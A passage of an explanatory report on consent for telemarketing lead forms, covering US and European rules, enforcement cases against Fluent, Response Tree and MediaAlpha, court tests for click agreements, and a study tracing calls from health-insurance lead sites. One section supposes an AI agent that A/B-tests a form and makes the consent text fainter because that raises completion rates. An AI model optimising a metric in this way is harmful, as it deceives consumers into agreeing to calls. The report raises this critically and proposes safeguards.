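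The ZIP code argument is weak. A homeowner lives in one ZIP code and usually types it into the form, so a site could show her only the installers that work there. The worry about loading times is harder to dismiss. NCLC replied that people already wait for results on airline and hotel sites, and that the comment the coalition cited contained no evidence that shoppers would leave. But NCLC offered no measurements of its own. Also, an airline can show a final price on screen, while pricing a new roof or a loan often takes a conversation.

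The two sides also disagreed about when the shopper should see the sellers' names. The coalition proposed that sites collect consent first and reveal the companies after matching. NCLC objected that she would still be agreeing before she knew who would call or how many. LendingTree asked for an exception for "curated comparison shopping", and QuinStreet supported the request. The FCC had not granted one when it postponed the rule.

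Small businesses had interests on both sides. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms in the federal government, warned that the rule could significantly raise costs for those that buy and sell leads. The FCC accepted that asking for consent one seller at a time takes more work, but noted that nobody had supplied figures. On the other side, small-business owners fed up with telemarketing calls filed 397 comments before the FCC's deadline and another 191 after it, according to NCLC.

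The FCC estimated that unwanted and illegal calls cause at least $13.5 billion in harm a year, but it didn't estimate how many of those calls the rule would have prevented. It argued that stopping even a small share would justify the cost. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't show how many calls the rule would have stopped or how much it would have hurt comparison shopping.

Most of the consumer groups' objections were about policy, which the court held couldn't change the meaning of the statute. Their argument about subject matter has more legal force. For calls that aren't marketing, the FCC had long limited consent to the reason a person gave her number. In 2015, for example, it said that a person who gave her number to a healthcare provider had consented to calls closely related to the reason she gave it. NCLC argued that the "logically and topically" requirement did much the same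 for marketing.

This doesn't save the rule, because the rule would have applied even to someone who had expressly asked for calls on another subject. But it may help a car-loan shopper who clicked "Continue" and then got automated calls about loan consolidation. Nothing in the Eleventh Circuit's decision would prevent her from arguing that she never agreed to those calls.

### Rules that still limit partner lists

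The definition the FCC restored still requires clear authorisation and a conspicuous disclosure, and a form that hides its partners may meet neither requirement. Even after *Bradford*, which accepted spoken consent, callers still need express consent. The FTC can also challenge consent obtained by deception, as it did in its case against the lead generator Response Tree.

The rules for the National Do Not Call Registry are even narrower, and the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that the Eleventh Circuit's opinion didn't address them. Signed permission to contact a number on the registry must state that the person agrees to be contacted by "this seller", and a bare reference to "our partners" doesn't identify any seller.

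The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR) has a requirement for prerecorded sales calls that is close to the FCC's vacated one-to-one consent rule. The seller must obtain a written agreement "from the recipient of the call", after clearly disclosing that its purpose is to authorise prerecorded calls. The agreement must show that the person is willing to receive calls "by or on behalf of a specific seller" and include their phone number and signature. The seller can't make the agreement a condition of buying anything.

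Under FTC guidance quoted in TCPAWorld's *FTC Guidance Still Bans Third Party Lead Generation* (2025), a consent agreement must identify a single seller and doesn't extend to affiliates or marketing partners. The guidance also bars the seller from relying on a third party, such as a lead generator, to obtain permission. In a compliance guide to its own rule, the FCC likewise described the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR) as requiring one-to-one consent.

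Even a form with a separate box for each company may not satisfy the FTC, because the lead generator, rather than the seller, collects the agreement. But NCLC argues that a lead generator can collect consent if it is acting as the seller's agent, and that otherwise it can send the shopper to the seller's own website. The rule's wording allows this reading, since a company can obtain something through an agent. However, a seller that only buys leads from a website would struggle to show that the site is its agent.

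TCPAWorld takes the FTC's position to cover AI calls as well, though the guidance it quotes refers only to prerecorded messages.

The TSR also has large gaps. According to the FTC's guide to the rule, it doesn't cover banks, most calls to businesses, or insurance calls where it would conflict with the state law regulating them. It still covers an outside company that phones people on a bank's behalf. An agent that calls roofing firms to sell them software is generally outside the TSR, although the TCPA still applies if it uses an AI voice to call their mobiles.

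These gaps weaken one of NCLC's arguments. It told the court that the FCC's rule couldn't ruin lead generators because the TSR had required the same thing since 2010. But the companies that brought the case worked in insurance, where, as NCLC acknowledged, the TSR applies unevenly. The FCC's rule would also have added the threat of private lawsuits.

**Medicare.** The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services adopted its own consent rule in April 2024, effective that October. It covers outside marketing organisations that sell Medicare Advantage and Part D plans, the private health and prescription-drug plans within Medicare. One such organisation can share a person's data with another only with that person's prior written consent, given separately for each recipient. The disclosure must be transparent and prominently placed. In July 2024 a federal court in Texas declined to suspend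 the consent requirement while a trade association challenged it.

The Medicare rule applies earlier than the TCPA because it restricts sharing the data as well as making the call. A lead generator that sells a pensioner's details without the right consent breaks the rule even if the buyer's salespeople dial by hand or never call.

The table shows how three versions of a form would fare if the buyers planned AI voice calls. It assumes that the TSR covers the calls, which a company might dispute. The last column applies only to leads for Medicare Advantage and Part D plans.

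| What the visitor sees | TCPA | TSR, as the FTC reads it | Medicare rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click for "our partners", with 400 names behind a link | Open to challenge. The caller must prove that she clearly agreed to its calls. | Fails. It doesn't identify a single seller. | Fails. She must consent separately for each recipient. |
| One box that names three companies on the page | Can be valid if the disclosure is clear. | Fails. It covers three sellers. | Fails for the same reason. |
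| A separate box for each company | Can be valid if the disclosure is clear. | Names one seller per agreement, but still fails if a lead generator collects it independently. | Can be valid if the disclosure is prominent and covers sharing her data. |

A company that calls people under the first version therefore takes the greatest risk, even though the one-to-one rule is gone. That version saves the website some work, but the caller has to defend the consent in court.

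### "Specific" consent in Europe and the UK

European law defines consent more strictly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". "Specific" refers mainly to the purpose for which a company will use the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adds in its 2020 guidelines on consent that the request must name all other organisations that want to rely on the original consent.

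The European position falls between the two American ones. A European form can name several companies, which the FCC's rule would not have allowed under one consent. But the vague "affiliates" that satisfied the Eleventh Circuit in *Gorss Motels* would not be enough. The Board also objects to bundling purposes. In one of its examples, a retailer makes a single request for customers' consent to send them marketing and to share their details with other companies in its group. The Board considers the consent invalid because customers can't accept one and refuse the other.

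The UK kept the same definition after leaving the EU. Its separate rules on electronic marketing allow a company to play automated marketing messages to a person only if she has given the caller her consent. The rules define an automated system as one that can dial a series of numbers and transmit sounds that are "not live speech". An AI voice agent calling a list of numbers would appear to fit. Most live sales calls by humans need no prior consent unless the person has objected or registered her number with the Telephone Preference Service, the UK's do-not-call list.

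French regulators have acted against companies that buy the data. In January 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Foriou €310,000 for phoning people to sell loyalty programmes. Foriou had bought their details from data brokers, who collected them through online prize contests and product-testing offers. The forms had prominent buttons for entering the contest and accepting marketing, and a less visible link in the text for entering without accepting. The CNIL found that people who clicked the buttons had not given valid consent. Foriou had put requirements in its suppliers' contracts, but the CNIL held that the company was still responsible for ensuring the consent was valid.

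The CNIL fined the retailer Hubside.Store €525,000 in April 2024 over its use of people's data for texts and calls. In May 2025 it fined Solocal Marketing Services €900,000 for sending marketing texts and emails without valid consent and for passing people's data to its clients. In both cases much of the data came from contest and product-testing sites.

France has since extended the need for consent to human sales calls. Until August 11, 2026, a company could generally phone consumers who hadn't put their numbers on Bloctel, the national do-not-call list. A law passed in June 2025 now requires their consent first, unless the call relates to an existing contract with the company. The consent must be specific and revocable, and the company has to prove it. A French salesperson who dials numbers from a contest list by hand now needs that proof for every consumer on it. In most of the United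 States, he could phone them without consent if their numbers weren't on the Registry.

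## Judging a form that collects consent

A click is good evidence of consent only if the person could tell what she was agreeing to. To judge a form, a lead buyer has to go through it as she did, preferably on a phone, starting with the advertisement that brought her there. A buyer who reads the small print first gets the wrong impression, because she would have seen it last, if at all.

Two U.S. Department of Justice complaints describe such forms in detail. *United States of America v. Fluent, LLC* (2023) concerns a New York company with thousands of websites that offered rewards and job listings. *United States of America v. Citizens Disability, LLC* (2025) concerns a firm that represents people claiming Social Security disability benefits and that bought most of its leads from Fluent and another lead generator, Digital Media Solutions. Both defendants settled, so the details of the forms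 below are allegations.

### Going through the page as a visitor

Judging a form starts with the promise that leads people to it. One of Fluent's affiliates sent job seekers an email with the subject "RE: Your upcoming Interview", which linked to a page with a large UPS logo. A woman who thinks UPS wants to interview her will assume it needs her phone number to arrange a time. A 2018 presentation for Fluent's staff argued that emails and banner advertisements could be "more aggressive and ambiguous than a landing page", because disclosures had to become clearer only as people got closer to buying. The government said this was legally wrong and that Fluent's later pages didn't clear up the deception.

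The next thing to judge is the button, because the visitor learns from its label what her click will do. Super-Sweepstakes.com, which supplied leads to Citizens Disability, asked where to send "YOUR $50,000.00 if you win" and had a button marked "CONFIRM YOUR ENTRY". Fluent's reward sites showed a gift card above the visitor's name and number, already filled in, with a tick box marked "I CONFIRM". She couldn't tick it to confirm that her details were correct without also agreeing to sales calls.

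The consent text may be hard to see or leave out important information. On Super-Sweepstakes, it was in small blue type on a blue background, below the button. CouponQlik.net, another of Citizens Disability's sources, promised free coupons. Its small print had the visitor agree to be contacted by phone or email but didn't name who would contact her. Fluent also put consent text inside surveys. One question asked about a family history of cancer, and the fine print above it treated any answer as consent to calls about the drug Zantac from a law firm and unnamed "third parties".

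Forms often put the callers' names behind a link. The Super-Sweepstakes link opened a list of about 290 companies, including solar firms, insurers and lawyers. Fluent's list had entries such as "CAC" and "RMC", and one client used the name "Support First" to sell cruises, home warranties and hearing aids. Fluent also let clients transfer calls to advertisers that weren't on the list, so even someone who read every name couldn't have known who would call.

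Finally, the buyer should check whether the promised service exists by completing the form and seeing what arrives. Between February 2017 and March 2020, 187 million people registered on Fluent's reward sites, and 7,527 of them, or about one in 25,000, received the reward that had attracted them. A $1,000 reward required 25 "deals", many of them trial subscriptions that turned into monthly bills.

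Citizens Disability and its contractors made more than 25.7 million calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry between 2019 and 2022, allegedly without valid consent. Recorded calls in one campaign told people that they had "recently inquired" about disability benefits, though most of the sites that supplied the leads had offered coupons, prizes or other unrelated things. Citizens Disability said it had audited the sites, so either the audits missed this problem or the company bought the leads anyway. The FTC announced a $2 million penalty and an order requiring the company to monitor its lead generators. The company avoids part of the penalty if it pays $1 million within a year.

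Fluent agreed to pay $2.5 million, destroy the consumer information it had collected and stay out of robocalls, according to the FTC. According to the complaint, Fluent made $93.4 million from selling more than 620 million leads in 2018 and 2019, so the penalty was less than 3% of that revenue. Fluent said it shared the FTC's concerns about robocall technology, CBS News reported in *"Consent farms" enabled billions of illegal robocalls, feds say*.

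### Response Tree's quotes and invented origins

Response Tree, a lead generator in Irvine, California, allegedly ran more than 50 consent farms. The Justice Department sued the company and its president, Derek Thomas Doherty, in January 2024, after a referral from the FTC.

One of the sites, PatriotRefi.com, offered mortgage refinancing quotes. Homeowners typed in their details and pressed "GET YOUR FAST FREE QUOTE". Many or all of them never received a quote, the FTC alleged, and Response Tree put their details up for sale. Buyers then phoned them about solar panels, hearing aids and car warranties. The lawsuit traced more than 85,000 calls to leads from PatriotRefi alone, according to the Orange County Coast.

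The consent text was careless as well as hard to read. Rothermel and Prapaisilp reproduce it in full in *FTC Bans Lead Generator from Participating in Robocalls in $7 Million Settlement*. It began "By clicking Submit", although the button was labelled "GET YOUR FAST FREE QUOTE". The company's name was missing from the part about phone calls, so the homeowner agreed to be contacted by an unnamed party "and their marketing partners". Those partners could call about "related products and services", but hearing aids are not related to the cheaper mortgage the homeowner wanted.

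At its peak, the business offered an average of 10,000 "real-time" leads a day, and up to 50,000 on some days. It sold millions of leads between 2019 and 2022, the FTC alleged. Prices ranged from one cent to more than $100 a lead, according to MediaPost.

The government alleged that Response Tree got some of these leads from somewhere other than its own forms, then falsified the metadata, the technical record of where a lead came from, to make its sites look like the source. According to TCPAWorld's *2024 and the FTC Comes Out Swinging* (2024), Response Tree built the sites after it had sold the leads they had supposedly produced. A buyer could have found a good form on such a site and still learned nothing about the lead. Comparing the date on the lead with the date the site went live would have been more useful.

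Response Tree and Doherty settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The proposed order, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Response Tree LLC* (2024), set a $7 million civil penalty but suspended all of it based on their sworn financial statements. They owe the full amount if they hid assets. The order also banned them from lead generation, robocalls and calls to Registry numbers. A federal court entered the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit Against Lead Generator for Assisting and Facilitating Illegal Robocalls*.

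The order also required Response Tree to write to everyone who had received its data, telling them not to use it for telemarketing and to destroy any they hadn't yet used. A buyer with a few thousand unused leads would have lost what it paid for them.

### When a click makes an agreement

The main federal ruling on Fluent's forms came from a dispute about arbitration. Stephanie Hernandez and Erica Russell had visited two of Fluent's reward sites, according to the company's records, and later received calls or texts selling debt relief. They sued under the TCPA. Fluent and the debt-relief company replied that the women had pressed "Continue" and so accepted terms requiring arbitration.

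Judges Watford and Baker (2022), in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network*, rejected this argument by different routes. Watford wrote the main opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Unless the company can show that a visitor actually knew about the terms, he held, they bind her only if two conditions are met:

1. The website gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.
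2. She does something, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that unambiguously shows she agrees to them.

Fluent's pages failed the first condition because the notice was in tiny grey type, and larger, brighter elements drew attention away from it. The links were the same grey as the words around them, and underlining alone didn't make them obvious enough. The pages failed the second condition because they never explained what the click meant. The notice read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", and the button only invited the visitor to continue. Watford suggested the wording "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions." PatriotRefi's "By clicking Submit" was also defective by that standard, because it referred to a button the visitor couldn't see.

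The court in *Berman* didn't decide whether the women had consented to the calls. A federal court in Massachusetts took up the question of consent the next year, in a case about the Super-Sweepstakes website. Heather Gaker had put her mobile number on the Registry in November 2019. In January 2020 someone entered her details on the site from an internet address near her home, and in April Citizens Disability called her seven times. She didn't remember the site but didn't dispute that she was probably the visitor. Citizens Disability had a consent certificate with a replay of the visit.

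Judge Kelley (2023), in *Gaker v. Citizens Disability, LLC*, used *Berman* and other cases on web contracts as a guide to whether Gaker had consented to the calls. The court ruled for Gaker without a trial and found that completing the form wasn't valid consent, according to the later complaint by the U.S. Department of Justice. The certificate seems to have been an accurate record of a bad form. The small print began "By clicking confirm your entry I consent", much like the wording Watford suggested, but it did little good in small navy type on a royal blue box at the bottom of the page.

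Judges still disagree about how strict the test should be. In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected all five versions of a question-and-answer site's sign-up screens in *Godun v. JustAnswer*. It refused to give designers a checklist because small differences in layout can change the result. Some of the screens had a pre-ticked box next to the words "I agree". Goldman points out in *Another TOS Formation Failure in the 9th Circuit* that the court would have enforced the agreement if visitors had ticked the box themselves.

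Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the *Godun* opinion, also wrote separately to criticise the precedent he had applied. He thought that it came close to demanding "magic words" and that a reasonably careful person knows underlined text is a link. If his view prevails, a legible "I agree" beside a button may be enough, though that would not help a form whose text is too faint to read.

A form can pass the *Berman* test and still be dishonest. The test is about whether an agreement exists, and the FTC can still act against a page that has readable small print but a false promise at the top.

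### Repairing a form

Suppose a lead generator advertises "free money for a new roof" and sends people to this invented page:

> **You may qualify for a $9,000 roof grant!**
>
> Name, mobile number and ZIP code (all required)
>
> **CHECK MY GRANT**
>
> *In small grey type:* By clicking Submit, I confirm my details and agree that you and your partners may contact me about home and other services using automated technology.

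The word "partners" links to 300 names. There is no grant, and the site sells each visitor's details to roofers, solar firms and insurers.

| What the visitor sees | Defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A $9,000 grant | It doesn't exist, and better small print can't fix that. | Offer something she will receive. |
| "CHECK MY GRANT" | The label gives no hint of sales calls. | Ask about calls in a separate box. |
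| Small grey type under the button | She can easily miss it. | Use full-size text above the button. |
| "By clicking Submit" | No button has that name. | Use the button's real label. |
| "I confirm my details and agree" | One click does two jobs. | Let her refuse calls and still continue. |
| "Your partners" | She can't tell who will call. | Name one company. |
| "Home and other services" | This covers almost anything. | Limit it to roofing. |
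| "Automated technology" | She won't expect an artificial voice. | Mention the voice. |
| A required mobile number | She can't get the offer without giving it. | Make the number optional. |

The repaired form belongs on the roofer's own website, because the FTC reads its rule on prerecorded calls as requiring the seller to obtain the agreement itself:

> **Get an estimate for a new roof from Harlow Roofing**
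>
> Name, email address and home address
>
> ☐ **Harlow Roofing may also phone me with roofing offers.** These sales calls may use an automatic dialler, recorded messages or an artificial voice, even if my number is on a do-not-call list. I can get an estimate and buy a roof without agreeing to this.
>
> Mobile number (only if you ticked the box)
>
> If you tick the box, clicking "Email my estimate" signs your agreement to these calls.
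>
> **EMAIL MY ESTIMATE**

The box starts unchecked and all the text is the same size. A court would still look at the finished page, since a flashing picture beside the box could distract people from the text. Harlow Roofing also has to send the estimates. This page will probably collect fewer phone numbers than the grant page did, which is a problem if somebody has told an AI agent to collect as many as possible.

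### When an agent tests the form

Companies often compare versions of a page by showing each to some visitors and keeping whichever does best. An AI agent could write the versions, run the tests and start again from the winner with little human help. A natural target is the completion rate, the share of visitors who submit the form.

Suppose 400 of every 1,000 visitors to a lead form would submit it if they didn't notice the consent text, and half of those who notice it leave. The agent tests one version with prominent text, which 80% of the 400 notice, and another with faint text, which 10% notice.

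| Per 1,000 visitors | Prominent text | Faint text |
|---|---|---|
| Would submit if they noticed nothing | 400 | 400 |
| Notice the text | 320 | 40 |
| Notice it and leave | 160 | 20 |
| Submit the form | 240 | 380 |
| Submit it after noticing the text | 160 | 20 |

The faint version raises the completion rate from 24% to 38%, while the number of people who notice the text and still submit the form falls from 160 to 20. The numbers are invented, but making the text harder to notice increases submissions whenever some people object to the calls. If a share *n* of these 400 people notice the text and a share *r* of those leave because of it, the number who submit is 400 × (1 − *nr*), which rises as *n* falls.

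The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone. It might try a paler grey for the text, then move the text below the button, then change "Agree to calls" to "Continue", and keep each change because more people finished the form.

People responded to the same incentive in the Fluent case. In June 2019 a Fluent executive asked All Inbox, one of the company's largest publishers, what would happen if it had to stop "implying or promising" job interviews. All Inbox's vice president answered that it would "have a huge impact", because these claims appeared in over 90% of its advertisements and "easily perform the best". All Inbox kept the claims, and the executive did not object, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. These were advertisements written by people, not consent text, but the exchange shows a company keeping a false claim because it got results. The emails also include a description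 of the problem, whereas an agent that reached the same wording through hundreds of small tests might leave only a record of rising scores.

Barring the agent from editing the consent box is sensible but not enough, because the rest of the page can also help make the notice inconspicuous, as it did in *Berman*. The agent could still add a countdown timer or a bigger picture of a gift card. Someone should therefore check the whole page on a phone before each new version goes live.

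The company can also change what it scores the agent on. It could ask a sample of people, just after they submit the form, who may now call them and whether the caller might use an artificial voice. If the score counts only people who can answer, the agent no longer gains by hiding the consent text. In the example, the prominent version would probably score much higher, since 160 of the people who submitted it had noticed the text, compared with 20 for the faint version.

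In a private lawsuit, a lawyer asked Fluent's general counsel whether the company had tested if consumers knew what they were agreeing to. The general counsel answered by asking what part of the TCPA "requires that consumers be aware that they've given consent". A company might avoid such a test because a bad result could be used against it in court, but a company with that worry already suspects that its visitors don't know what they are agreeing to.

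## Following contact data after the form is submitted

Visitors can't see where their details go after they submit a lead form, even if they read every word of it. To find out, Vekaria and colleagues created a fictitious shopper for each of the 105 health-insurance lead sites they had identified, filled in the forms and waited to see who contacted them.

### One invented shopper for each site

Each shopper had a phone number and an email address that the researchers used on only one site, so they could trace any call to that number to a single form. The shoppers' street addresses were in ten US states and were real, because lead companies check that an address exists. Most shoppers were about 38, and those on the 16 Medicare sites were 68.

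Phone numbers often still receive calls meant for a previous owner, so the researchers monitored all 105 numbers for 30 days before submitting any forms. The numbers received fewer than 15 calls in total. The researchers then submitted 21 forms each weekday for a week and logged every call, text and email for 60 days. They let each call ring for up to a minute and never answered.

A second round tested opting out. The researchers created another 105 shoppers, submitted all the forms on one day and waited 72 hours for the first calls. They had divided the shoppers at random into three groups:

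- For the phone group, they called the numbers the sites provided for opting out and added the shoppers to the National Do Not Call Registry.
- For the email group, they wrote to the sites' opt-out addresses and clicked unsubscribe links.
- For the control group, they did nothing.

They again monitored all the shoppers for 60 days. They also bought 396 leads from QuoteWizard, NextGen Leads and Aged Lead Store to see what buyers receive.

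### What left the page before the click

On most of the sites, outside companies received the visitor's details as she typed them. The most common recipients were two services that issue consent certificates, TrustedForm (on 76% of sites) and LeadiD (on 62%). Their scripts recorded each keystroke in the form. TrustedForm's script captured email addresses, phone numbers and health conditions before submission on 59 sites, and LeadiD's did so on 53.

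If someone typed in her number, read the small print and closed the page, these companies already had the number even though she had agreed to nothing. The study doesn't show that either service sold details from abandoned forms. But ActiveProspect, which runs TrustedForm, also sells software that routes leads to buyers and auctions them, so its role goes beyond neutrally recording the visit.

A second leak seems to come from careless design. On 70% of the sites, a visitor's submitted details became part of the page's web address. Advertising and analytics scripts routinely collect the address of the page they run on, so domains belonging to Google, TikTok and Microsoft's Bing also received identifying details.

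In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that 73 third parties received names, phone numbers or email addresses. In the results section, they report 99 for "personal and sensitive information", which may cover more kinds of data, but they don't explain the difference. MediaAlpha, one of the most common recipients, received contact details from 13% of the sites.

### Buying other people's details

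None of the three platforms asked the researchers to prove that they ran a real business or checked what they would do with the data. Some wanted a driving licence or a Social Security number, but only to set up billing. A fourth company, ZipQuote, questioned a request for people with particular health conditions. It then asked the researchers to certify that they would use the leads only for marketing, but a dishonest buyer could have certified the same thing.

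The researchers tested how quickly a lead goes on sale by targeting the ZIP code of one of their own shoppers on QuoteWizard. They bought her record for $4 as they filled in her form.

The records included names, phone numbers, dates of birth and household sizes. NextGen's records also had fields for pregnancy, prescriptions and medical conditions. The medical-condition field was empty in all 304 leads from NextGen and Aged Lead Store, either because nobody had reported a condition or because a seller had removed the answers.

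Besides making up heights and weights, QuoteWizard altered or dropped other data. Its form asked for income as a range, but the record contained only the top of that range. If a woman chose "$25,000 to $50,000", the buyer would see an income of $50,000. The form also asked about smoking and employment, but the buyer never received those answers. Aged Lead Store left every income blank.

All this can happen in one or two sales. A buyer can see that something is wrong with Aged Lead Store's 200 identical heights, but 200 identical consent entries look normal because every lead for sale is supposed to have consent.

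### How many calls the forms produced

About four-fifths of first calls came within 24 minutes, and 78% of the shoppers received at least one call. The paper gives three different figures for the total number of calls.

| Calls | Calling numbers | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,214 | 1,240 | The first round, in the results section |
| 6,802 | 1,439 | The second round, which tested opt-outs |
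| 6,819 | 1,053 | The first round, according to the introduction |

Help Net Security's *Health insurance lead sites sell personal data within seconds of form submission* reported 8,214 calls, the better supported of the two figures for the first round. It fits both the "over 8,000" in the paper's abstract and the researchers' count of 1,319 caller-shopper pairs, which at an average of 6.2 calls each comes to about 8,200.

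Two other published numbers can't be right for a 60-day period. The results section gives an average of 281 calls per shopper and a maximum of 1,676, and Help Net Security repeated the maximum. But the 82 or so shoppers who received any calls got 8,214 in total, or about 100 each, and the daily counts show that the shopper on moneygeek.com received the most, with 660.

A hundred calls in two months is still a lot for one form. While 42% of the calling numbers were used to call only once, one shopper got 151 calls from a single number. The typical shopper's phone rang for a total of 19 minutes over the 60 days, and the worst-affected shopper's, on quote.com, rang for more than four hours. Shoppers on moneygeek.com sometimes got several calls at once.

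In 59% of calls, the caller's area code matched the shopper's. The researchers treat this as neighbour spoofing, which means faking a local number so that people pick up. Some of these callers may instead have rented real local numbers, since more than 80% of the calls came through internet phone companies that supply numbers in bulk.

Some callers probably broke Florida law, which allows a company at most three sales calls on the same subject to the same person in 24 hours. In 22% of 87 pairings of a caller with a Florida shopper, the caller went over that limit, and some callers made up to 13 calls in a day. Since nobody answered, the researchers can't prove that the calls were about the same subject, but a company is unlikely to have 13 different subjects to call about.

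The shoppers also received 674 texts, and only 14% of them explained how to opt out. Just five of the 188 numbers that sent texts also made calls, so blocking a caller would rarely have stopped the texts.

Shoppers received far fewer emails (166, to 22 shoppers), but these show most clearly who had obtained the data, because a sender's domain often identifies the company. The shopper on compare-health-insurance.com received emails from three other companies' domains and a Gmail account, although she had given that email address only to the original site.

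### What opting out achieved

The introduction to the study reports that every opt-out method significantly reduced contact. The results are weaker than that.

Average call volume did not differ detectably between the phone group and the control group. The phone group's average was 0.98 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to 2.80. Daily calls to the phone group did fall over time, and it was the only group with a statistically significant decline. But that decline alone isn't enough to credit the opt-out, because a lead loses value as it ages and callers may give up whether or not anyone opts out.

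The researchers also compared each group's calls in the week before the opt-out with its calls in the last week of monitoring. Relative to the control group, daily calls rose by 5.07 in the phone group and fell by 4.56 in the email group. However, an email seems unlikely to stop phone calls, and the email group had received significantly more calls than the control group on average. These results look more like noise than an effect. Each group had about 35 shoppers, and some sites produced hundreds of calls, so chance could have put several of the busiest sites in one group.

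Emails declined in every group, including the control group, so most of that drop was probably ageing too. Texts hardly differed between the groups.

The researchers also never picked up to tell a caller to stop, and their phone provider didn't let them reply "stop" to a text. Putting the numbers on the Registry may have had little legal effect, because the consent text on lead forms typically covers registered numbers. The study gives little reason to think that opting out through a lead site works, but it doesn't show what happens when someone refuses each caller directly.

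Complaints offer some evidence on whether phone opt-outs work. The researchers used an AI model to sort 7,432 reviews and complaints about companies behind the sites, which people had sent to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. In 783 of them, people described phone opt-outs as ineffective, and in 176, people said marketers got around a block by calling from new numbers. People whose requests worked had little reason to complain, so these counts don't give a failure rate.

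### What unanswered calls leave open

The phone numbers received few or no calls in the month before the forms were submitted, so the forms very likely caused the later calls. The callers' purpose is unknown, a weakness the paper's reviewers also pointed out. Because each number was given to only one website, a call can be traced to that website, but not to a particular sale of the lead. The caller might have been the site's own sales team, a company that bought the lead from the site, or a company that bought it from a reseller.

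The study covers one product in one country. Leads for roofing or loans may be shared differently, and so may leads in Europe, where the law on consent is stricter. The shoppers didn't answer calls, which could also have inflated the totals, since automatic diallers often retry unanswered numbers. Still, the pattern was fairly stable, as sites that produced many calls in the first days of one round tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.70.

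*No Good Options* (Killelea, Harden-Stein and Volk, 2026), a smaller study, fills part of the gap because its researchers answered the phone. They invented two West Virginians, Dani and Jen, and entered their details on the top three sites for each of four Google searches, such as "ACA enroll". Every site was a lead generator, and hundreds of calls and texts followed. A researcher spoke to 20 sales representatives, ten as Dani and ten as Jen.

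All but three of the representatives steered them towards products without the Affordable Care Act's protections. Dani qualified for a subsidised plan at $184 a month, but one representative told her she would have to pay $800. Jen had type 2 diabetes, which the products on offer would probably not have covered. Twenty conversations about one state are a small sample, but they suggest that the callers do sell health cover, though often not the kind the person searched for. Even on the phone, Killelea and colleagues often couldn't tell which company had made the first contact.

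### MediaAlpha's buyers

The FTC had MediaAlpha's internal messages, so it could see parts of the trade that outside researchers can't. In its case, which MediaAlpha settled in August 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, the FTC described what happened to leads after the auction. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the allegations, the data for sale included people's pregnancy status and health history.

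Hundreds of companies bought leads from MediaAlpha each year, and some were lead generators themselves. Simple Health, a telemarketer, bought nearly $900,000 of leads on the platform and sold more than $1 million of them there. In 2024 a federal court entered a $195 million judgment against Simple Health and its former chief executive over what the court called a "classic bait and switch scheme". A person whose details reached a company like this couldn't know whether it would call her, resell her details, or both.

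The FTC alleged that buyers also used MediaAlpha's leads to sell products people had not asked about, including identity-theft protection and debt relief. As of April 2024, one telemarketer that regularly bought leads from MediaAlpha's "Obamacare" sites had never sold a plan that met the Affordable Care Act's standards. MediaAlpha repeatedly encouraged it to bid more for those leads.

MediaAlpha's staff knew what could happen after someone submitted a form. In 2023, a manager accidentally entered her own phone number while testing one of the company's forms, and a senior director responsible for compliance joked that she should "get a new number".

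The settlement terms in the FTC's *Stipulation as to Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment* (2025) try to ensure that people's data is shared only as they agreed. MediaAlpha may pass on a person's details only if that person agreed after seeing the name of every company that will receive them. Buyers of healthcare leads must certify what they will use the data for, whom they will share it with and what those companies will do with it. MediaAlpha must also identify everyone who has bought healthcare leads from it since February 2020 and tell them to destroy the data they received.

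Under the terms, a company is not a buyer if it only trades directly with a lead generator through software that MediaAlpha licenses to them. MediaAlpha can therefore supply the technology for a sale without having to collect these certificates from the company that receives the data.

On the same day, the FTC announced a $100 million settlement with Assurance IQ, which also sold health plans by phone. The agency alleged that during the calls, Assurance's telemarketers misled people about costs and benefits, for example by claiming that limited plans covered pre-existing conditions. It also alleged that the company charged people without their informed consent.

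### How permission grows with each sale

Reselling a lead can't expand what the person agreed to, but it can easily leave the next buyer with a record that appears to allow more. Suppose a woman on a quote site agrees to calls about health insurance from the site and 80 listed partners. The site sells her lead to an aggregator, which sells it to a broker, which sells it two months later to a debt-relief company that uses an AI voice agent.

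| | What she agreed to | What the last buyer's file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call | The site and 80 listed partners | "Consent: yes", with no names |
| Subject | Health insurance | "Insurance and finance" |
| Number | The landline she typed in | A mobile number the broker added |
| Date | March 1 | May 2, when the broker sold the file |

The debt-relief company has no permission to call her mobile with an artificial voice, even if nobody in this example lied. The aggregator may have dropped the consent text because its database had no column for it, and the broker may have added the mobile number as a service to customers.

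Contact data can reach buyers whose names the consumer never saw. When Vekaria and colleagues joined the three platforms as buyers, nobody added them to the partner lists shown to consumers. They could have phoned hundreds of real people who had no chance to read their name or agree to their calls. Longer lists wouldn't solve this, and the lists are already very long. In slides for an FTC conference in March 2026, Vekaria and colleagues showed lists of 82, 2,351 and 8,663 marketers. According to the FTC, MediaAlpha's lists often ended with links to further lists.

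Proof of valid consent can also get lost. If the woman had ticked a box for one named insurer, and a broker sent that insurer only "Consent: yes", the insurer would have her agreement but no way to prove it. The TCPA requires the caller to prove consent, so calling her could cost the insurer as much as if she had never agreed.

### How resale brings back someone who opted out

One click can authorise thousands of companies to contact someone, but a request to stop usually reaches only one of them. In 2023 more than 171,000 people sent do-not-contact and similar requests about calls, texts and emails connected with MediaAlpha's sites and platform. The FTC alleged that MediaAlpha could take days to notify all the buyers of a person's data, and that they kept calling in the meantime. In its standard reply, MediaAlpha warned people that they "may need to make a similar request of anyone who contacts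 you".

One woman asked MediaAlpha to stop the calls, and the company said it would pass on her request. More than two weeks later she was still getting calls. MediaAlpha reassured her again, but nearly a week later she reported three more calls in a single day.

Resale can also undo a refusal that a company has already recorded:

1. On March 1, a woman fills in a form. The site sells her lead to an insurer and to a broker.
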